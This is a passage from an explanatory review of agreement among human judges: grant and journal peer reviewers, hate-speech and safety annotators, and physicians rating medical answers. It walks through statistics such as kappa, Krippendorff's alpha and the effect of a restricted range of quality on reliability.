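Reliability falls when reviewers see only the best applications, even if they judge as well as before. Suppose the total variance in scores is 1, with 0.34 coming from differences between proposals and 0.66 from disagreement and error, so that reliability is 0.34. Erosheva and colleagues put Pier and colleagues' sample at roughly the top 18% of submissions. If quality follows a bell curve and a funder picks out the top 18% perfectly, the variance between the remaining proposals is only about 0.07. Disagreement and error still contribute 0.66, so reliability drops to 0.07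 / 0.73, or about 0.10.

Real funders can't sort proposals perfectly, so some weaker ones get through. If a funder chose the top 18% using the average of three reviewers' scores, new reviewers of those proposals would reach a reliability of about 0.21, which is above the 0.14 upper limit of Pier and colleagues' confidence interval. A narrow range of quality could therefore explain much of the gap between 0.34 and zero, but perhaps not all of it.

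Part of the rest may come from how statisticians estimate reliability. The standard method gives an estimate of exactly zero whenever the proposals' average scores vary less than they would by chance from reviewer disagreement alone. With two or three reviewers per proposal, this can easily happen even when the true reliability is above zero.

Erosheva and colleagues also demonstrated the effect by discarding the worst-rated NIH applications and recalculating reliability. The estimate was zero once they kept less than about 70% of the applications. This probably overstates the problem, because they selected applications using the same scores they then used to measure reliability. Doing so narrows the differences between applications' average scores but leaves most of the disagreement among reviewers of the same application. Under the bell-curve assumptions above, reliability would still be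 about 0.26 if new reviewers scored the top 70%.

Reliability can even be lower where reviewers disagree less. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders that score applications from 1 to 7. At the Foundation Dam, reviewers differed from the average score for an application by only 0.54 points, the smallest gap of the four. At the Kavli Trust, they differed by a full point. But a single review was less reliable at Dam, at 0.18, than at Kavli, at 0.26, because the scores at Dam were bunched together. (Kavli had only 12 reviewers, so its figures may say more about those people than about its process.)

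A low coefficient for a shortlist is therefore weak evidence that the reviewers lack a common standard, but it does show that their scores are a poor way to choose within the shortlist.

### Panel discussion

After NIH reviewers submit their scores, they meet to discuss the stronger half of the applications, and everyone on the panel then gives a final score. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) tested the effects of these meetings in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, a paper from the same project as the 2018 replication. They divided 42 reviewers into four panels, which drew on the same pool of 25 applications, and filmed the discussions. Before each panel met, three of its reviewers scored each of its applications.

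Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose sharply within panels and fell between them.

| | Within a panel | Between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 0.090 | 0.231 |
| After discussion, the three assigned reviewers | 0.553 | 0.095 |
| After discussion, the whole panel | 0.665 | −0.052 |

The fall in agreement between panels is smaller than it looks, because the top row includes every application, while the other two include only those that a panel discussed, which span a narrower range of quality. For the discussed applications alone, agreement between panels was already −0.012 before discussion.

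The scores themselves provide better evidence of divergence. For the 12 applications that more than one panel discussed, the gap between the highest and lowest panel averages grew from 0.71 to 1.31 points after discussion. That result is borderline (p = 0.051), but it doesn't suggest that discussion helped the panels find a common standard. Pier and colleagues also cite a Finnish experiment in which two panels reviewed the same 65 applications and discussion didn't improve reliability.

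Two panels scored the same application differently after discussion, although the assigned reviewers on each had given it an average of 3.0 before the meetings. On one panel, all three reviewers settled on a 4. The chair then remarked that the panel had raised serious concerns and that 4 was "a very high score", meaning a favourable one, and all three moved to a less favourable 5. On the other panel, the average stayed at 3.0.

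Panels whose members challenged one another's scores more often also changed their scores more often. There were only four panels, so this is suggestive at best. The chair may also have been right about the application. But if discussion mostly corrected mistakes, different panels' scores should have moved closer together.

This is a problem for calibration, because members of a group can learn to apply the criteria the same way as each other but differently from other groups. Pier and colleagues suggest having every panel score the same standard applications, which would work much like the sample letters in Bouwer and colleagues' experiment.

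### Set questions for journal reviewers

Many journals ask reviewers for a free-form report and a recommendation, with no set criteria. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel found an average intraclass correlation of 0.34 between reviewers and an average kappa of 0.17.

The first figure matches the reliability of a single NIH score across the full range of applications, although NIH reviewers have explicit criteria. This comparison is crude, because papers differ from proposals and journals' submissions may cover a different range of quality. Still, if written criteria greatly improved agreement among scientists, we might expect noticeably higher reliability at the NIH.

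The publisher Elsevier came closer to a direct test in August 2022, when it added nine questions to the review forms of 220 journals. *Structured peer review* (Malički and Mehmani, 2024) analysed 107 manuscripts, each with two reviewers, from 23 of the journals. Malički and Mehmani had helped write the questions.

| Subject of the question | Full or partial agreement |
|---|---|
| Structure and flow | 72% |
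| Statement of limitations | 67% |
| Tables and figures | 64% |
| Emphasis on strengths | 64% |
| Enough detail to replicate the study | 60% |
| Clarity of objectives | 58% |
| Need for language editing | 58% |
| Conclusions supported by the data | 53% |
| Appropriate, well-described statistics | 52% |

Reviewers agreed least about the statistics and the conclusions, which matter more than structure to whether a paper is right. The percentages are rough, however. Most answers were free text that Malički and Mehmani sorted into categories. They counted a plain "yes" and a "yes" with suggested changes as partial agreement, which raised the figures. Manuscripts where they couldn't compare the answers, for example because one reviewer had skipped the question, stayed in the total and lowered the figures. They also didn't correct for agreement by chance.

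The reviewers made the same final recommendation for 41% of manuscripts, compared with 31% at the same journals between 2019 and 2021. The rise of ten percentage points is encouraging but amounts to about 11 of the 107 manuscripts. The study did not randomly assign journals or reviewers to use the questions, and the journals may have changed in other ways since 2021. The sample also included only papers whose two reviews arrived within the first two months, and quick reviews may differ from slow ones.

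If the questions did help, it may be because they made reviewers consider topics they would otherwise have left out. About half of the reviewers also submitted a traditional report, and these reports covered a median of only four of the nine topics. About 71% of the reports discussed statistics, but only 16% asked for specific limitations. Some reviewers may have omitted topics because they had already covered them in their answers, so the reports would probably have covered more without the questions.

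The questions had no weights and no rule for turning the answers into a recommendation, so two reviewers could give the same answers and still disagree about whether to reject a paper.

### Feedback on past scores

Unlike written criteria, feedback on scores shows reviewers how they compare with their colleagues, but not what to look for in a proposal. Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021) tested such feedback in a randomised trial with 42 reviewers at the Foundation Dam, reported in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*.

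Both groups judged each proposal's eligibility, considered its quality on the same 13 criteria and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10. The general group received one report before reviewing began, with only the number of proposals in the previous round and the distribution of the whole committee's scores. The individual group received a report comparing each reviewer's own scores with the committee's, and another during the review period, when reviewers could still revise what they had submitted.

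Individual feedback didn't bring reviewers' scores closer together than a general report did. The only significant difference was that reviewers who received the general report agreed more often about eligibility. These results don't show that feedback or criteria are useless, because every reviewer received some feedback and both groups had the same criteria.

The later Norwegian data, which include reviews from Dam, suggest why the individual reports did so little. Telling reviewers they are unusually harsh or generous can help only if those tendencies cause much of the disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated in 2026 that removing every reviewer's general tendency to score high or low would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how individual reviewers judged individual applications.

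Differences in strictness mattered much more among the untrained students who gave the Dutch pupils' letters overall scores than among the Norwegian reviewers. Many of those reviewers had scored dozens of applications on a familiar scale, so there may have been little difference in strictness left to correct.

Training can teach people to use a scale consistently. The 2021 paper describes an experiment by Sattler and colleagues in which reviewers who took an online course reached a reliability of 0.89, compared with 0.61 for those who received only written information. But the reviewers were given descriptions that corresponded to particular scores and had to supply the right number. The experiment therefore didn't test the hard part of reviewing, which is deciding which description fits a proposal.

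In 2026, Hesselberg and colleagues recommended clearer criteria, more structured forms and better examples. These are sensible guesses given where reviewers disagree, but the team had no experiment comparing different criteria and expected modest gains.

### Reasonable disagreement and luck

In *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (2012), the philosopher Carole Lee, one of the researchers behind the work on restricted range, questions whether low agreement is a fault to fix. Researchers who measure reliability often assume that if two reviewers disagree, at least one must be wrong, as would be true of two thermometers giving different readings in the same room.

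Lee draws on Thomas Kuhn's account of how scientists choose between theories. Kuhn argued that scientists share values such as accuracy, simplicity and breadth of scope, but that these values are imprecise and can conflict, so two scientists can disagree without either making a mistake. One may find a theory simple because it has few equations, while another finds it complicated because the equations are hard to solve. They may also disagree about how much accuracy to give up for simplicity.

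Reviewers could disagree about novelty, significance and rigour in the same way. Editors may also choose reviewers because they know different things. A statistician and a clinician would probably notice different problems in a drug trial. Lee concludes that low reliability doesn't by itself show that peer review is arbitrary. Researchers would have to find out how much of the disagreement is reasonable to know that.

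Some of the evidence fits Lee's view. Pier and colleagues' reviewers were consistent with themselves. The Norwegian reviewers whom funders had chosen for their subject expertise disagreed about 15% more than others, after adjustment for other factors, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Experts may see more debatable points in a proposal than generalists do, but funders may also send them the most difficult applications. Neither result shows how much of the disagreement is reasoned. Testing whether reviewers give the same application the same score twice would help answer that question.

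Hesselberg and colleagues accept that reviewers can legitimately disagree, but reply that this still leaves applicants dependent on luck. If a different set of reviewers would probably have reversed a decision, the outcome depends too much on who read the application, even if all the reviewers had excellent reasons.

Luck can play a large part in which applications win funding. At the four Norwegian funders, the average score for an application had a reliability of between 0.50 and 0.65. If two independent panels each funded the top 20% of the same applications, and scores followed a bell curve, the second panel would fund about 43% of the first panel's choices at a reliability of 0.50 and about 53% at 0.65. The overlap would be 20% if both panels chose at random, so review is much better than chance.

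Chance affects funding decisions most near the funding line. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the weaker applications but only 33–35% of the best. The cut-off was hypothetical. Reviewers' scores differed more on the weaker applications, but those differences rarely changed the decision, because an application rated fair and one rated terrible both fall well below the cut-off.

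Reviewers may also be poor at predicting which good proposals will succeed. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) describes a reanalysis of NIH grants in which scores gave some indication of later results for the top 2%, but almost none for the rest of the top 20%. The NIH usually sets its funding cutoff between the top 10% and 20%. Erosheva and colleagues are right that reliability over the full range of applications is much better than zero, but this does little to help applicants near the cutoff.

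Lee's argument and the reply are compatible, because reviewers can disagree for good reasons and still produce unfair results for applicants. A stricter rubric with fixed weights could make decisions more repeatable, but it would do so by choosing one reasonable view of science over the others. Averaging more reviews reduces the role of luck without making that choice, but Hesselberg and colleagues estimate that reaching a reliability of 0.75 would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application, while the four funders averaged three to five.

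Both Hamilton and Forscher et al. discuss a cheaper alternative, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and then choose among the rest by lottery. This wouldn't make reviewers agree more, but it would stop funders from treating small differences between good proposals as meaningful.

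## Hate-speech labelling with and without detailed guidelines

None of the peer-review studies randomly assigned some reviewers to detailed criteria and others to none, so it's hard to tell how much the criteria helped. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021; formally published in 2022) reports an experiment of this kind on hate speech. It also introduced a distinction, taken up by later researchers, between two kinds of rating data.

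The researchers hired 60 people in the UK through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. Every rater labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal view | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Full guidelines, behind a link | 93.7% | 0.78 |
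| Short definition | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | One sentence | 72.5% | 0.15 |

All three prompts first asked raters to imagine coming across the post on social media. After the question, the first prompt added, "We want to understand your own opinions", and told raters to ignore what other people might think. The second added, "We are trying to collect objective judgments", and told them to disregard their own feelings. The third defined hate speech as a post that is "1) abusive and 2) targeted against a protected group (e.g., women)", or against its members for belonging to it.

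To provoke disagreement, the researchers used only posts on which three raters had split two to one in an earlier project. There was therefore a lot of disagreement for the guidelines to remove. They would probably help less on an ordinary sample, where many posts are clear-cut.

### From raw agreement to kappa

Raw agreement was 20 percentage points higher with detailed guidelines than with personal views, but kappa was almost four times as high. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the chance agreement behind each figure:

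chance agreement = (observed agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa).

The agreement expected by chance is (0.739 − 0.20) / 0.80, or about 67%, for the personal-view group and (0.937 − 0.78) / 0.22, or about 71%, for the group with guidelines. The first group's agreement was therefore only about 7 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 33, while the second group's was about 22 points above, out of a possible 29.

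Chance agreement was this high because the raters used one label much more than the other. Röttger and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which calculates chance agreement from how often the whole group gave each label. Chance agreement of 67% therefore means that about 80% of the group's answers were the same label, and 71% means about 83%.

### Why the short definition didn't help

Raters given the short definition agreed no more than raters given none. They still had to decide for themselves what counts as abuse and which groups are protected, and naming a criterion does little to improve agreement if each rater has to interpret it.

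Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, list five things for a definition to address:

- which groups can be targets
- whether socially dominant groups count
- whether it matters who is speaking
- what in the text has to connect the abuse to the group
- what harm the words could lead to

The short definition partly covers the first and fourth. A rater would still have to guess whether to count an insult to men or a slur that someone uses about their own group. Such gaps are common, and Khurana and colleagues found that none of the 20 English hate-speech datasets they reviewed had a definition that took the speaker into account.

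Röttger and colleagues also found that the personal-view and short-definition groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about, which suggests that raters with the short definition filled the gaps with their own opinions. The short-definition prompt also lacked the instructions to judge objectively and disregard personal feelings, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the guidelines, though they probably explain most of the difference between 0.15 and 0.78.

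An earlier experiment had a similar result. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, randomly assigned 56 people to judge 20 German tweets about refugees either with or without Twitter's definition of hateful conduct. Those given the definition saw it above every tweet, but it didn't consistently improve reliability. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 across the groups and questions.

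Breaking a definition into smaller questions may improve agreement. In a pilot with 24 raters, *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020) compared a yes/no label based on the Maltese Criminal Code with a scheme that asked about several features of a comment. The researchers then derived the yes/no label from the answers, counting a comment as hate speech if it was negative, targeted a minority and contained a suggestion or a threat. Kappa was 0.69 with this scheme and 0.54 with the legal definition. Part of the gain may come from the researchers' fixed rule for combining the answers, since raters using the legal definition had to supply their own.

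Lengthening a definition seems to do little by itself to improve agreement. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 354 Americans rated news articles for four kinds of bias, using either short or long definitions. The long versions added explanations and examples of the same concept. Alpha was 0.40 with long definitions and 0.35 with short ones, a small difference given that the confidence interval for all definitions combined ran from 0.34 to 0.44. To raise agreement, guidelines probably have to settle cases that raters would otherwise decide differently, and more explanation of the central idea may not do that.

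### Applying a standard without sharing it

Röttger and colleagues showed that crowd workers can apply someone else's standard consistently, even to posts that had divided earlier raters. The experiment doesn't show whether the raters' own views converged, because the prompt told raters to put those views aside and nobody asked the group with guidelines what they personally thought. All 20 raters in that group could have labelled a post "not hateful" because the guidelines required it, even if half of them found it vile.

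Ross and colleagues did ask about opinions, with mixed results. People who saw Twitter's definition wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% among those who didn't. The definition may have changed their minds, but it came from Twitter's rules on what users may not post, so anyone who had just said that a tweet met it had an obvious reason to say that Twitter should ban the tweet. Offensiveness ratings on a six-point scale hardly differed, at 3.49 with the definition and 3.42 without it.

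High agreement also doesn't show that the guidelines were right. The earlier raters' majority verdicts split the 200 posts equally between hateful and not hateful, but about 83% of the answers from the group with guidelines were one label. At least about a third of the group's answers must therefore contradict the earlier majority. The earlier verdicts each depended on a single vote and may well be worse, but as with the NIH panels, agreement within one group didn't lead to agreement with another.

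Wessel and colleagues measured how much the choice of standard can affect ratings, using three reasonable definitions of "linguistic bias" from existing research. On a scale from 1 to 6, raters gave the articles an average of 3.77 when the definition concerned word choice, 3.40 when it concerned grammar that hides or shifts responsibility, and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels.

### Prescriptive and descriptive data

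Röttger and colleagues call data prescriptive if raters apply one chosen standard, and descriptive if raters record their own beliefs. They argue that neither is better in general, but that researchers should decide which they want before collecting labels.

A social media company that needs software to enforce its content policy wants prescriptive data. The policy may be mistaken, but outsiders can at least read it and object. A researcher studying who finds which posts hateful wants descriptive data, because detailed guidelines would keep raters from recording their own views.

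Disagreement between raters in prescriptive data is a fault, because either a rater misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were unclear. Disagreement in descriptive data may instead reflect a real difference in beliefs or a careless mistake. In descriptive data, kappa can therefore measure how subjective the task is, but not how good the data are.

Prescriptive and descriptive labelling both take a lot of work to do well. Prescriptive guidelines can grow very long (a whistleblower leaked 300 pages of Facebook's in 2021), and they never cover everything. Descriptive data need many raters per item to represent a population. Röttger and colleagues cite a project that collected judgements from 641 people, but on only 15 posts.

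They are most critical of datasets that fall in between, where vague instructions let raters use their own standards but researchers keep only one label per post. Majority voting would give the same label to a post that 11 of 20 raters find hateful and one that all 20 find hateful. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, reports that most still reduce several ratings to one label, 48 of them by simple majority.

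*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines what majority voting loses in HateXplain, a dataset whose raters labelled posts as hateful, offensive or normal. Whether a post was hateful or merely offensive accounted for 42.6% of the disagreement. The paper attributes this to raters' different thresholds for harm, but vague definitions of the two labels could produce the same pattern.

Preference ratings for chatbots can have the same problem, because a reward model gives each answer a single score even if the raters each judged quality by their own standards.

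### Tests on conversations with chatbots

Later researchers have tested parts of this argument on AI systems, though without repeating the three-group design. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, compared paragraph-long definitions of harmful content with much longer documents they call constitutions. The harassment constitution has over 300 lines, with decision steps, exclusions and worked examples.

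Berlin and Swanda had six language models label real ChatGPT conversations with and without detailed guidelines. The largest drop in disagreement was between two models judging whether a user intended harassment. They disagreed on 22.9 per 1,000 conversations without the detailed guidelines and 0.4 with them. Berlin and Swanda attribute the drop to explicit exclusions, such as fiction with no real target. This fits the idea that guidelines help by settling borderline cases. But exclusions also make "yes" labels rarer, which reduces raw disagreement even if the models are no better at telling cases apart. Both researchers work for Cisco, which sells this kind of system.

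Four human raters used the constitutions to label 392 conversations from a safety benchmark. For non-violent crime, three of the raters disagreed on about 30% of conversations, compared with 8% for three language models. When three yes/no answers are split, two of the three pairs disagree, so pairs of human raters agreed about 80% of the time.

Some raters put a conversation under a related category and didn't consider whether it also belonged in this one. Others reacted to alarming words without following the decision steps. Berlin and Swanda argue that the documents are too long for people to keep in mind, so raters fall back on intuition. That's plausible, but no human group used the short definitions, so the study can't show whether the long ones made people more or less consistent. The researchers acknowledge that better training might also have helped.

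Language models seem to benefit from guidelines written for humans. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) compared minimal instructions with the original guidelines on several labelling tasks. The guidelines substantially improved performance for every model and dataset tested.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied how human raters depart from an intended standard. They used 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, each rated for safety by 123 people. For each rater, they fitted a small set of rules that predicted the rater's labels, such as "unsafe if the user spreads a falsehood and the model changes the subject". They then compared these with rules fitted to experts' labels.

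Some raters called a conversation unsafe whenever the user behaved badly, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's response. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without correcting the user, or when it asked friendly questions about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such responses safe, but the instructions didn't clearly cover them.

Oesterling and colleagues treat the first pattern as a misunderstanding and the other two as ambiguity in the policy. The labels alone can't fully support this, because a rater who marks down every conversation with a hateful user may understand the task and think the chatbot should have been firmer. The researchers do recognise that clarifying a policy often means choosing between values.

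### Recording which guideline applied

Asking raters which guidelines they used is a more direct way to check whether they are following them. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guideline-centred method in which raters record every guideline that applies to an item instead of assigning a label. The researchers then convert the guidelines into labels by a fixed rule. If they later want different categories based on the same guidelines, they can change the rule without hiring raters again.

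Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on 200 sentences from news articles. One pair of raters labelled each sentence as subjective or objective in the usual way, with 12 guidelines to consult. Another pair recorded only which guidelines applied.

| | Usual labelling | Guideline-centred |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha for labels, first 100 sentences | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Alpha for labels, second 100 sentences | 0.62 | 0.58 |
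| Alpha for guidelines, first 100 sentences | not recorded | 0.29 |
| Alpha for guidelines, second 100 sentences | not recorded | 0.39 |
| Average time per 100 sentences | about 60 minutes | about 150 minutes |

The new method took two and a half times as long and didn't make raters agree more about the labels. Only two people used each method, so the small differences in alpha could easily be due to the individual raters rather than the methods.

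The method did reveal disagreements that ordinary labels hide. The guideline-centred pair chose different guidelines for 115 of the 200 sentences, but still gave the same label to 66 of those. They therefore had at least partly different reasons for 44% of the 151 sentences on which their labels agreed. Not all of these differences are mistakes, since two guidelines can apply to the same sentence. After discussion, the pair resolved 15 of the 115 disagreements by keeping both raters' choices.

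The raters who used ordinary labels said they relied more on their own criteria as the study went on and consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. They may have learned the guidelines well enough not to need them, or they may have drifted back to their own standards, and their labels can't show which. Having raters record which guideline applies makes such drift easier to detect but doesn't rule it out, because a rater who has already decided that a sentence sounds subjective can look for a guideline to match. Hiding the labels makes this harder, much as hiding the total did for mathematics teachers, but anyone who reads 12 guidelines about subjective and objective writing can probably guess the labels.

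## Physicians rating medical answers as a whole and sentence by sentence

Raters can apply a written criterion to a whole answer or to each sentence in it. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *LONGQAEVAL*, also called CQA-Eval, by having physicians rate answers to patients' questions. Physicians in both conditions had a codebook with definitions and examples of each criterion, so the study compared coarse and fine uses of criteria, not ratings with and without them.

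The researchers took 100 questions that patients had sent to K Health, an online medical service, and collected three answers to each. One came from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. They then hired six other physicians on Upwork, a freelancing site, for $25 an hour. These raters had between 3 and 15 years of experience with patients. Three of them rated each answer on a five-point scale from "disagree" to "agree" for three criteria:

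- correctness, or whether the answer fits current medical knowledge
- relevance, or whether it addresses the question the patient asked
- risk disclosure, or whether it tells the patient about risks and contraindications

For sentence ratings, the physicians saw the full answer with one sentence highlighted and rated only that sentence, repeating this for six randomly chosen sentences per answer. Each physician rated the same answers both ways, in alternating blocks, so differences between physicians can't explain the results. Some physicians may have remembered an answer from the first time they rated it, which would make the two methods look more alike than they are.

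### Agreement on each criterion

Agreement depended heavily on the criterion. The table gives Randolph's kappa, a version of kappa explained below.

| Criterion | Whole answer | Single sentences | Sentence ratings combined into one verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Risk disclosure | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Bologna and colleagues suggest that physicians can check whether a sentence is correct against what they know, but that relevance depends on several sentences together. For example, one patient asked what causes ringworm, and the physician's answer ended with a sentence about antifungal drugs. That sentence isn't about causes, but many patients would want the information. Two raters could easily agree that the answer as a whole was relevant but disagree about its last sentence.

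The definition of relevance, which was whether an answer addresses all of the patient's concerns, may have added to the problem. Few single sentences could do that, so physicians may have had to decide for themselves what relevance meant for a sentence.

Agreement on risk disclosure was low under both methods. Bologna and colleagues point out that raters have to work out what the answer should have said, and a missing warning isn't in any of the sentences they rate. They suggest trying a checklist of risks.

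*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced the medical model Med-PaLM 2, reports a similar pattern. Three physicians answered 12 rating questions about each of 140 long answers. Randolph's kappa was above 0.8 for ten of the questions and lower for the two about missing content and unnecessary information.

A checklist can make this kind of judgement easier. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had medical experts assess answers to 200 questions, half of them from the same collection of patient questions. Pairs of experts reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.512 when judging whether single statements were factually correct, but 0.742 when judging completeness, even though completeness is a property of the whole answer. For completeness, the experts checked whether the answer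 supported each statement on a must-have list, so they didn't have to decide what a complete answer would contain.

So whether raters judge a whole answer or a single sentence may matter less than whether they have something definite to check it against. People can still disagree about what belongs in a good answer, but with a list, whoever writes it makes that decision.

### Randolph's kappa when nearly every answer is correct

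Kim and colleagues' 0.512 for single statements looks far worse than Bologna and colleagues' 0.90 for single sentences, but much of the gap may come from the choice of coefficient. Randolph's kappa assumes that raters who guess would use every category equally often. With k categories, chance agreement is 1/k, so

kappa = (observed agreement − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

With three categories, chance agreement is 33%, so a kappa of 0.90 means raters agreed 93% of the time. With two categories, chance agreement is 50%, so a kappa of 0.88 means they agreed 94% of the time.

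The Med-PaLM 2 researchers chose Randolph's kappa because some of the faults they asked about were rare, and rarity can lower Krippendorff's alpha, much as it lowers ordinary kappa. But Randolph's kappa can be very high even if raters can't agree on which few items are faulty.

This may have happened with correctness. On a scale from 0 to 1, sentence ratings averaged 0.98 for GPT-4, 0.93 for Llama and 0.99 for the physicians who wrote answers, or about 0.97 overall. If two raters each called 97% of items correct and picked the other 3% at random, they would still agree 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). That gives a Randolph's kappa of 0.91 with three categories and 0.88 with two. The reported values are 0.90 and 0.88.

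This calculation is rough because it treats the average score as the share of "correct" verdicts. If many of the lower ratings were neutral, that share would be smaller and the physicians' agreement would exceed chance by more. The same calculation for whole answers, which had an average score of about 0.88, gives 79% agreement by chance, and the physicians agreed on about 83%. A coefficient that accounts for how often raters use each category could therefore shrink or even reverse the advantage of sentence ratings.

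*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) provides better evidence that physicians can agree about correctness. Ten physicians judged answers from five models. Many of the answers were wrong, and two of the models had only about 14% and 17% correct. The physicians agreed 84.1% of the time on average, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.612 and a prevalence-adjusted kappa (the same as Randolph's kappa when there are two categories) of 0.682. These figures are lower than 0.90, but the physicians had many more errors to find.

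The measured level of agreement also depended on the coefficient in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), where agreement on the same ratings was generally modest by Randolph's kappa but poor by Krippendorff's alpha.

### Merging the scale and combining the sentences

Before calculating agreement, Bologna and colleagues reduced the five-point scale to three levels by merging "agree" with "partially agree" and "disagree" with "partially disagree". This can raise kappa a lot. If two raters choose the same level on the five-point scale for 60% of answers, Randolph's kappa is 0.50. If half of their disagreements are between levels that are merged, agreement on the three-level scale is 80% and kappa is 0.70.

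The researchers merged the levels for both methods, so merging alone doesn't explain the differences between them. But merging probably removed more information from the whole-answer ratings. "Partially agree" is a natural rating for an answer with one mistake in eight sentences, and merging puts that answer in the same category as a flawless one.

The researchers combined the sentence ratings into one verdict per answer, using different rules for different kinds of criteria. An answer counted as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect, as relevant if any sentence was relevant, and as disclosing risks if any sentence discussed them. The strict rule for correctness makes sense in medicine, where a single wrong dose can hurt someone.

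The rule for relevance is so lenient that almost every answer should pass, and raters should nearly always agree. But a kappa of 0.29 with two categories means that they agreed on only about 65% of answers. In the other 35%, one physician found at least one relevant sentence and another found none. Some physicians were probably using a much narrower idea of relevance than others, since it's unlikely that so many answers contained nothing relevant to the question.

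### Short answers and missing information

The two methods also led to different conclusions about who gave the best answers. The physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness when raters judged whole answers and 0.99 when they judged single sentences. Scores for the two models changed much less, from 0.92 to 0.98 for GPT-4 and not at all for Llama.

Physicians also wrote the shortest answers, averaging 106 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 124 for GPT-4 and 170 for Llama. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook length and polish for correctness, a kind of halo effect, and that judging one sentence at a time made the ratings fairer.

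That's plausible, but raters might have had a good reason to mark down some short answers. An answer can mislead a patient by leaving something out, even if every sentence in it is true. Raters can take this into account when judging the whole answer, but have nowhere to record it when judging a highlighted sentence. Bologna and colleagues acknowledge that sentence ratings may also miss errors that arise between sentences. The whole-answer scores are more valid than the sentence scores if the short answers left out important information, but less valid if length misled the raters.

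### Time, workload and consistency

Physicians took an average of 239 seconds to rate a whole answer and 460 seconds to rate six of its sentences. To see whether fewer sentences would be enough, the researchers drew random sets of three from the ratings they had already collected. Scores based on three sentences had a correlation above 0.8 with scores based on all six. The physicians' sentence-based scores varied less than their whole-answer ratings for correctness and risk disclosure, and slightly more for relevance.

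The correlation partly reflects overlap, because the three sentences are also half of the six. Even if the ratings of different sentences were completely unrelated, the expected correlation would be √(3/6), or about 0.71. The time saving is an estimate that assumes rating half the sentences takes half of the 460 seconds, or 230, which is slightly less than a whole-answer rating takes. The real saving is probably smaller, because a physician has to read the full answer either way.

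At the end of the study, the physicians answered a survey based on NASA's Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. They rated each method on a seven-point scale, where higher numbers mean more of the quality being rated.

| | Whole answers | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| Physical demand | 3.67 | 4.33 |
| Time pressure | 3.83 | 3.50 |
| Success | 6.00 | 6.33 |
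| Effort | 4.00 | 4.83 |
| Frustration | 2.50 | 1.50 |

The physicians found whole answers easier to rate, but they felt more successful and less frustrated when rating sentences. One physician found highlighted sentences tricky because they still had to be read in context. Another preferred them despite the extra mental work because the ratings had more depth. These differences are weak evidence, since there were only six respondents and the gap in success, for example, was two points in total across all six. Feeling successful also doesn't show that the ratings were accurate, and the physicians' average confidence during the task was almost identical for whole answers (3.37 out of 5) and sentences (3.40).

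The physicians also rated six answers a second time at the end of the study, which helps to explain why they disagreed.

| Same rating as before | Whole answers | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 97.2% | 86.4% |
| Relevance | 86.1% | 63.9% |
| Risk disclosure | 47.2% | 66.7% |

When physicians rated risk disclosure in whole answers a second time, they repeated their earlier rating less than half the time. Two different physicians agreed about as often (49%, calculated from a kappa of 0.24 with three categories). This suggests that physicians disagreed about risks more because they were unsure than because they had different standards of quality. However, six physicians each re-rated only six answers, giving 36 repeated ratings per criterion, and Bologna and colleagues don't base any recommendations on them.

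### Earlier evidence from long summaries

Bologna and colleagues tested whether an earlier finding about summaries would hold for medical answers and other criteria. In the earlier study, *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) collected ratings of 120 long summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. The only criterion was faithfulness, meaning that the source supports everything in the summary. Raters either scored a whole summary or gave a yes/no verdict on each clause, and the researchers averaged the clause verdicts into a score. Three raters judged each summary under each method.

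| Average standard deviation between raters, on a 100-point scale | Whole summary | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |
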